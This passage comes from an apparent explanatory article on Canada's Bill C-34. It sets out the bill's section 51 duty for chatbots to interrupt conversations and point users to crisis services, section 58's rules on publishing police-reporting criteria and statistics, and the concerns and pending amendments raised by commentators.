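In *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge*, law professor Nunnelley (2026) objects to debating a reporting duty on its own. She points out that health professionals who report threats also have other duties, which include protecting privacy, obtaining informed consent and acting in the patient's interest. If legislators copied only the duty to report, Martin could be reported to the police without having the protections that make it safe to confide in a therapist.

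### What Canada's bill would require

The text of Bill C-34 is less drastic than some of its critics suggest. Section 51, as published by the Parliament of Canada, requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment, which is valuable at 12:20 at night. The section doesn't say how long the interruption must last, so Wren could presumably show Martin the number and then keep talking to him while he decided whether to call.

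The law firm Osler notes in *Bill C-34 at a glance* that the bill would not require companies to search for harmful content. But in practice section 51, like California's law, would require some automatic detection.

The bill does not expressly require companies to tell the police. Section 58 requires them to describe their criteria, "if any", for reporting to the police, and to state how many reports they made and which agencies received them. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as a duty to publish policies and statistics, not a duty to act. The bill therefore requires companies to respond in the chat but lets them decide whether to refer a case to the police. Neilson fears that fines of up to 3% of global revenue will lead companies to report too much. That risk is smaller than it would be under a reporting duty, because the bill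 sets no fine for failing to call the police. It could grow, because section 52 lets the government add further measures for such conversations by regulation, and those might include police reports.

Outsiders could check some of the work. The regulator would learn the circumstances of each police report, but companies would have to leave them out of the public version. The bill doesn't require companies to report whether the police found any danger.

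Legislators can still add that question. In early December 2026 the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).
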